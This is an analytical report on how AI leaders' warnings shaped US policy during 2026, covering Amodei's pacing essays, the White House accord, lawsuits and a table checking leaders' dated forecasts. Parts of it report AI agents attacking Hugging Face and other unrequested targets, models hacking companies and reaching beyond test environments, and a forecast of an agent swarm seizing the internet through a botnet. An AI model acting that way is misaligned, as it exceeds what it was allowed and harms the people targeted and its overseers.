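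They sent a similar letter to Anthropic, whose models had hacked companies in three incidents without its knowledge, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A third letter asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to hold public hearings where the companies' chief executives would testify under oath. Democrats needed Johnson because the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena, as *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains. Johnson had met Altman in June and afterwards described a "light touch" framework.

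### Whether words or models moved officials

In the early months of 2026, warnings by themselves achieved little in Washington. Amodei published his essay on the risks of AI in January, and over the next two months the administration's most visible dealings with his company concerned a dispute over military contracts. After April 7 the administration, still at odds with Anthropic, began drafting a review of frontier models. Axios credits Mythos with "jolting" the administration into acting as gatekeeper. Trump signed the order eight days before the June essay came out, so the essay cannot have been a cause.

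However, Anthropic also chose to present Mythos as a danger when it announced the model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 help separate the influence of a model's abilities from that of its maker's description. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could do what the bypass had enabled Fable 5 to do, yet officials restricted only Fable 5, whose maker had spent two months describing the underlying model as dangerous. This suggests that the description mattered. But officials then limited GPT-5.6 because of what they found it could do, although OpenAI had campaigned against required approvals. The comparison is rough, since Mythos was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits and the administration had other quarrels with Anthropic. On balance, it suggests that Anthropic's warnings first drew officials' attention to the danger, and that officials then looked for it in other companies' models.

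The attack on Hugging Face is a better test because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI commented. Within three weeks of OpenAI's admission, members of both parties wrote to the company, citing the attack as their reason. The Democrats also cited Altman's podcast interview, but only to ask whether he had really paused training on all models and why he thought it was safe to resume. They treated his words as claims to check, whereas in 2023 Blumenthal had repeated Amodei's forecast without its qualifications.

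It is harder to tell what prompted legislation. On June 4, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft bill with a section on frontier AI, according to FGS Global (2026). The text of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's admission, and counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident. Given the earlier draft, congressional staff had probably written most of the new text before anyone knew of the attack.

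Industry leaders more visibly influenced how far officials went. After Sacks and others reportedly telephoned Trump in May, the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Trump cited the lead over China and did not suggest that current models were too weak to need a review. Altman's request for testing without approval did not depend on calling models weak either. By the summer of 2026, the companies that opposed stricter rules had largely stopped using that argument.

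## September to December 2026: leaders call for a slowdown and Washington responds

In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down, in case they were needed. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei argued that they were already needed. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and the heads of several rival companies now agreed that development should slow.

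### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. They would keep training models, and he expected that progress would still seem fast. Two things had convinced him of this over the previous few months.

The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

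The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

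This forecast assumes that capabilities keep rising quickly and that alignment improves little in the meantime. A slowdown is meant to give companies time to improve alignment. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used that time to work on alignment.

Amodei's plan had three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reports. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Any promise to slow down depends on this step, because outsiders who see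 only released models cannot tell how fast a company is advancing internally. Anthropic committed to the step at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require the other companies to do the same.

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But those supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank. An evaluator invited in by an AI company gets only the access the company chooses to give, until a law requires more.

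In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since the companies are competitors. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

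### Whether a slowdown made sense in 2023

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023. He thought the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He wrote that trying to solve alignment by studying them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models were an almost endless gold mine of insight.

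This is the old claim that existing models are limited, now made about earlier models. It is reasonable for one kind of research, since nobody can study how a swarm of agents misbehaves before such swarms exist. But it fits less well with what company leaders said at the time. Altman told senators in May 2023 that he worried about the models' capacity to manipulate people. Two months later Amodei based his forecast about biological weapons on a study of existing models, and accepted that safety standards might have to slow development.

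The argument also leaves out what legislators might have done with the time. In the same passage, Amodei wrote that pacing would now give society more time for public deliberation, which he thought was surely a good thing. Congress spent 2023 holding hearings on a technology that was changing faster than lawmakers could write a bill, so a slower pace might have been worthwhile then even if alignment researchers had learned nothing from GPT-4.

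### Rival leaders agree

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown on the day the essay appeared, according to Axios' *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Together with Amodei, they led the four labs that had dominated the American debate. Three of the four had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Unlike that statement, this endorsement concerned the present and a step that would cost their companies money.

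The leaders had agreed on few details. ABC News reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would use them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He and Amodei could both call for a slower pace and still disagree, as they had in June, about whether the government should be able to block a model's release.

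Musk's endorsement is also hard to weigh, because he signed the 2023 letter asking labs to pause and his own company later trained the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations.

### Trump and Congress react

On Monday, September 14, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance expressed caution, and Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. The Senate was more receptive. Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, said he had spoken on Saturday night with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about a "path forward" for legislation they were working on. He thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race.

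That conversation took place within hours of the leaders' statements, closer in time than almost anything else in the record. It is still only modest evidence of their influence, because Thune and Klobuchar were already working on legislation. At most, the leaders affected its timing or the attention it got.

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had pressed Altman for specifics in 2023, planned to offer a "kill switch" measure that Wednesday, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems if necessary. California's SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement two years earlier. A shutdown requirement is easy to explain, and legislators can support it without deciding how fast AI should advance. But it would have done little by itself in July, because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and a company can't shut down an attack it doesn't know about.

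Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI better shows what moved senators. He opened it the week before Amodei's essay appeared, and its subject was the attack. Hawley had heard a great deal about future dangers as the senior Republican at the 2023 hearings, but he opened this investigation because of something a model had done.

Democrats pressed for a stronger response. House Democrats met privately on Tuesday to discuss AI, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, arranged for experts to brief senators the next day. Ossoff, who was campaigning for re-election, called for sweeping action. In 2023 he had asked Altman to try defining which models would need a licence. Now he said he dreaded "the crushing weakness of our politics against the massive stakes of our times".

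Other senators also doubted that Congress could act, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said Congress had not managed election security or a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said that Congress never acted "until we have a holy heck moment". In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to the Associated Press. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety had also stalled repeatedly, even though it addressed an existing harm that legislators of both parties wanted to address. Congress's failure to pass an AI bill is therefore weak evidence of how senators judged the leaders' warnings.

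### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord calls for four layers of checks at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

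1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
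4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Recent events shaped the clause on unintended hacking. Mascellino notes that it followed disclosures by three of the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

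The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Amodei told journalists it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said it was something the whole industry could accept (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). The Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

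The accord is similar in legal force to the commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023, but the 2023 promises about testing and labelling exempted every model already released. The 2026 accord covers frontier models in deployment as well as in training, though it gives the government no power over them. There was little basis for exempting existing models once the leaders had stopped calling them too weak to worry about and those models had broken into real companies.

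Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, but somebody must first decide what those controls should prevent. The accord also does not address slowing down, the main subject of Amodei's essay. Its four layers concern how carefully a company watches its models, and a company could put all of them in place without slowing down. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

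### The government adopts the word "super intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

In November 2025, OpenAI had argued that AI at around its level at the time needed few new rules, while superintelligence would need something quite different. Official usage now gives both the same name, which removes a distinction on which OpenAI's policy had rested. Trump's choice of word expresses enthusiasm, and he vowed the same day not to "stifle" a technology he expected to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He accepted, and even exaggerated, the claim that existing AI is powerful, but drew the opposite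 conclusion from Amodei's.

Vance said the Trump administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By October 4, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that also included Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

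Congress had passed no law with binding duties for frontier models by early December. On November 30, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterms and would take control in January.

### Regulatory capture and the challenge to go first

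In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. He made the same accusation about the call for a slowdown, and challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily.

The charge has more force against pacing than it had against transparency laws, because the leader stays ahead if every company slows by the same proportion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure, but a critic could take commercial advantage to be the motive.

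Altman's and Musk's support counts against this explanation. Their companies were behind (in OpenAI's case, according to Karpf) and had the most to lose from a rule that kept companies in their current positions. Anthropic's June proposal would also have exempted small companies, since it covered only developers with very large revenues or research budgets. But the leader and its main rivals could all still benefit from a rule that made it harder for anyone else to catch up, so their agreement doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

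The standard reply to Sacks's challenge is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and talent, and its rivals release the dangerous model anyway. That reply is partly right, but it excuses a lot. ABC News points out that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked. The measures the leaders accepted immediately, such as outside evaluators, were a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model. OpenAI did give something up by postponing its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. But Basu adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

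Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is stronger evidence than an essay of what a company believes, because investors can sue if it conceals a material risk. But the risk of lawsuits also leads lawyers to include every danger they can think of. The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger to influence Congress, though it also shows that a company can warn of catastrophe and still raise money to develop the technology faster.

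Karpf's own objection is about who should decide. He agrees that commercial competition produces a race to the bottom and that regulation can change a technology's direction, but he wants people to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". This objection applies strongly to the second step of the plan, in which companies would help set their own limits, and even more strongly to the accord. It applies less to a statute, which Amodei had also requested.

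### The China argument

Trump and other Republicans feared that a slower pace would let China overtake the United States. Amodei gave the same fear as one of his reasons for rejecting a complete halt, but he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

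ABC News lists the agreements he thought possible. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models for dangerous abilities before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

If a country slows down and its rival does not, it can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead before the rival catches up. In May 2025 one senator put America's lead over China at about six months, while Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Unless the lead has grown substantially, or export controls on chips can widen it, pacing within democratic countries would let China catch up before they gained that much time. His second step therefore needs either the third step or strict export controls, and he supported both.

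The missile comparison is limited because satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what software a data centre is running. Amodei acknowledged that verification is difficult and did not claim to have a solution.

The administration's position on working with China was less uniform than its rhetoric. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). But in November Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's progress, which may be why both governments could accept it.

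### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web describes in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86*.

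The February decision makes Sacks's challenge harder for Anthropic to answer. The company had promised to stop on its own under certain conditions, withdrew that promise, and seven months later argued that everyone should slow down together. This position is coherent if the company has concluded that pausing alone does not work, but it means that Anthropic's restraint now depends largely on whether others agree to slow down too.

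The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Such a group can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words without agreeing on whether the conduct or the words should change. The statement is therefore good evidence of distrust but not of support for any particular policy.

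Amodei gave his fullest defence twelve days later in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic could improve its rivals' behaviour most when it was in the lead, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By his account, this influence works through recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

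OpenAI quickly adopted embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for this. But the same mechanism would not lead a rival to copy an expensive delay, because the rival would lose customers even as it gained recruits. Amodei said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

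### Two lawsuits over what the leaders said

On September 18, six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

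Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. But the subscribers must show that there was an agreement. Several executives who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily made one, and Altman's remark that OpenAI could act without waiting for anybody helps the defence. The legal risk would grow if the companies carried out Amodei's second step and negotiated limits. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

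The second suit asks for nearly the opposite. Non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* explains that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The argument is that a company can't easily defend continuing to build a product it publicly describes as a possible threat to everyone.

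Between them, the suits challenge the companies' proposal to slow down together and their failure to stop. Whatever the courts decide, each suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less about danger. That would be a real loss for legislators, who depend on those executives for much of what they know about unreleased models. A statute could remove part of the problem by specifying what the companies must do and which kinds of coordination are legal.

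### Five principles for a law

The second essay appeared on November 30 and offered an early outline of that statute. Amodei based it on five principles:

1. risk assessment requirements;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

The first has some basis in state law, since California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries. The second continues the outside testing system Amodei proposed in June, and the third would make a voluntary practice mandatory. The last two go beyond anything he had asked Congress for before. In 2023, OpenAI's founders had raised pacing only for future superintelligence projects, whereas Amodei wanted limits for a period that had already begun, which he called "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

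He still thought stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken several first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September.

Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that the proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Her article, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described Amodei as once again asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every frontier company.

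### Google DeepMind's two accounts of self-improvement

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, and the labs disagreed on whether AI was accelerating its own development. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. Decrypt covered the findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

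This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because of recursive self-improvement, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. The acceleration might have happened at Anthropic and not at Google. Hassabis had endorsed the slowdown anyway, so he evidently didn't think the case for it depended on an acceleration at his own lab.

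Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Progress may have changed in the weeks between the two accounts, or both could be true of the same period. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old rate of progress. AI would then be a major factor in the lab's gains even though progress was not speeding up.

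The October report deserves more weight than the interview on the question of acceleration, because it rests on measurements and the interview offers a general judgement. But a regulator enforcing a speed limit would have to know whether it was limiting the growth of capabilities or the share of research that AI does. In October, a cap on the growth of a capability index might not have restricted Google DeepMind at all, while a cap on AI's share of research could have restricted it even though its progress was steady. Amodei's phrase "full recursive self-improvement" suggests a limit on AI's share of research, and a rule based on it would have to define how "full" differs from what the labs were already doing.

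### A test of the leaders' influence

In the autumn of 2026, describing AI's dangers as urgent was not enough by itself for company leaders to bring about binding regulation, even in favourable conditions. The heads of four leading labs said nearly the same thing on the same day. They were talking about existing systems, could point to a real attack, and favoured a policy that would have slowed their own products. Twelve weeks later, they had a voluntary accord with no limit on pace, and Congress had passed nothing binding.

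Congress had only twelve weeks to act, and an election took up much of that time. California's legislature needed more than six months to pass SB 1047, with no president threatening to oppose it. Amodei's leading role in the warning may also have mattered. Basu calls him a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, so he was unlikely to persuade the White House, however many rivals agreed with him.

Reassuring senators in 2023 that licences were not for current models could have helped prevent a law, even if urgently telling them the opposite in 2026 could not produce one. A new federal law must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, so people who want one must win support at every stage, while people who want delay need to succeed at only one.

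The new Congress will provide a better comparison. Stanton expects Democrats could push a bill through over the next few years, though Trump could veto it. If they pass one in 2027 while company leaders are still saying what they said in September, the change of majority will be a more likely cause than Amodei's essays.

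## How accurate the leaders' statements have been

Members of Congress who take up an AI bill in 2027 will be able to compare more than three years of forecasts with what happened. Many are too vague to check. A promise that far more powerful systems are close has no deadline, and because AGI has no agreed definition, leaders can defend almost any forecast of it. But they have also forecast specific abilities by specific dates.

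### Twelve dated forecasts

The table below lists twelve widely reported forecasts of this kind that Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg made between the 2023 hearings and September 2026. It includes forecasts whose deadlines are still ahead or whose results nobody has published. Four come from one appearance by Amodei, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and choosing only some of those would have changed his score. The press repeats bold forecasts more often than cautious ones, so the proportion that came true is a poor measure of how well these people forecast in general.

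Much of the evidence about outcomes comes from the companies themselves, which have a stake in what it shows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) both rely on internal data. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, provides an outside check on the coding forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Source for the outcome |
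|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | Substantial risk that, without safeguards, models could supply every missing step towards a biological weapon | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly right | Bommasani and colleagues; Amodei (June 2026) |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Missed | Anthropic |
| Altman | January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly right | Anthropic; Angelo |
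| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, though later true of Anthropic | Redwood Research; Anthropic |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed | Anthropic |
| Amodei | March 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level "this year" | End of 2025 | Met in May 2025, as a precaution | Bommasani and colleagues |
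| Amodei | March 2025 | Powerful AI in two to four years; elsewhere, as early as 2026 or 2027 | March 2029 at the latest | Open | None yet |
| Zuckerberg | April 2025 | AI doing "maybe half the development" on one project within a year | April 2026 | Unknown | None found |
| Altman | June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights | End of 2026 | Met | Anthropic |
| Hassabis | September 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open | None yet |
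| Altman | October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI would have an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | OpenAI |
| Amodei | September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 | Open | None yet |

Musk's forecast, which he made in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is the most clearly wrong. In May 2026, after both his dates had passed, Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. Zuckerberg's forecast, quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), was modest and easy for Meta to check, but outsiders cannot check it without the company's figures.

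Some of the other forecasts were hard to get wrong. A claim that powerful AI could arrive "as early as" 2026 would not be wrong if 2026 ended without it. Amodei was more exact at the Council, where he said that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or perhaps four years. He was 70 or 80 percent confident and accepted that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him, although the forecast cannot be proven wrong until 2029.

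Altman's forecast of novel insights came true, on a fairly ordinary reading. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

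The leaders' general promise of much stronger models has held up better than their dates. The testing organisation METR measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time. Understanding AI explains that METR set those lengths by timing programmers it hired to do the tasks. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives 36 seconds for the original ChatGPT model of 2022. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours, 1,200 times as long. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. A legislator who ignored the dates and expected rapid progress would have predicted well.

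### Biological weapons and AI at work

The period Amodei named in his 2023 testimony began in July 2025, shortly after OpenAI's warning about novices and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Those safeguards belonged to Anthropic's third safety level. Amodei had explained at the Council that this level is for models that would let an unskilled person do things that otherwise take a PhD in virology, raising the number of people able to do great harm from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He had also said Anthropic might reach the level that year. But Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, so he had correctly forecast his own company's decision, which is easier than forecasting what a model can do.

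Nobody has publicly shown that a model can supply every missing step. OpenAI's o3 earned its high virology score by answering questions about laboratory work, not by doing it. In June 2026, a month before the period ended, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking, which suggests he did not think they had arrived on schedule. His forecast assumed that developers would add no safeguards, but they did add them, so the absence of an attack does not refute it. He was roughly right about when the danger would become serious enough to act on, but was probably too early in predicting when models could supply every missing step.

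The forecast about agents that Altman made in his blog post *Reflections* came true first among the people who build AI. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it. Most other companies noticed much less change, judging by the survey of executives that Angelo cited. Anthropic also found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, so most of the adoption came after Altman's deadline.

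His forecast of a research intern is harder to check because OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he introduced the goal in an October 2025 livestream and called it plausible. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The result is believable, since Anthropic reported similar abilities in its own models, but OpenAI's announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

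### The coding forecast

On March 10, 2025, Amodei told the Council that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the "may" and described him as predicting that AI would write all code within a year.

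Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, but he was describing programming as the area where AI was advancing fastest, so the natural reading is code in general. On that reading, his forecast was wrong. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts the AI-written share at about 25 percent at Google in late 2024 and 30 percent at Microsoft by mid-2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they had no reason to give low figures. Claude gave the forecast an F when The Information asked it for a grade soon after the six months ended.

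The general forecast may still have come true late. Looking back after a year, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested that AI might well be writing 90 percent of new lines by then, or more. The blog gave no data, but figures from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, make the guess less wild than it sounds. Users made about one billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Suppose that people still make a billion a year by hand and AI makes the rest:

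275 million × 52 ≈ 14.3 billion commits a year

(14.3 − 1) ÷ 14.3 ≈ 93 percent

The assumption is crude because commits vary greatly in size and some of the growth must come from ordinary automated scripts or new users. No single tool comes close to such a share. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5 percent of public commits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Even if the estimate is right, it describes a time about nine months after the deadline.

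On a more generous reading, the forecast applied only to Anthropic's code. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research doubted this. Anthropic later explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code, which engineers write quickly and often throw away. Anthropic's stricter measure, the share of lines merged into the main codebase that it can trace to Claude, rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80 percent by May 2026.

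In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If the filing used roughly the stricter measure, Anthropic passed 90 percent between May and September, some eight to twelve months after the latest date Amodei had predicted, even though it has perhaps the best access to the technology and the most reason to use it. If Amodei's own account is right, Anthropic passed 90 percent on the looser measure about a month after that date.

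Writing code is also only part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising. Claude led an estimated 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from almost none in February. It "collaborated" on about 90 percent, doing large pieces under close direction. The estimates depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They support what Amodei told the Council about the tasks left for programmers, which was the part of his answer that received the least attention.

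Anyone who took "90 percent of the code" to mean "90 percent of the programmers' work" would therefore have been misled, even at Anthropic and even a year later than predicted. The amount of code also gives an inflated impression. According to the filing, daily code output per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. When the figure was eight times, Anthropic had warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

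### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

A better test of that gain is whether Anthropic's models improve faster. METR was already examining this when Amodei attributed "drastically faster" progress to recursive self-improvement in September 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees.

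According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Amodei was therefore right about the direction and probably about the cause. Whether "drastically" fits a doubling is a matter of judgement. A doubling matters a great deal if it continues, but a factor of two is far less than 45.

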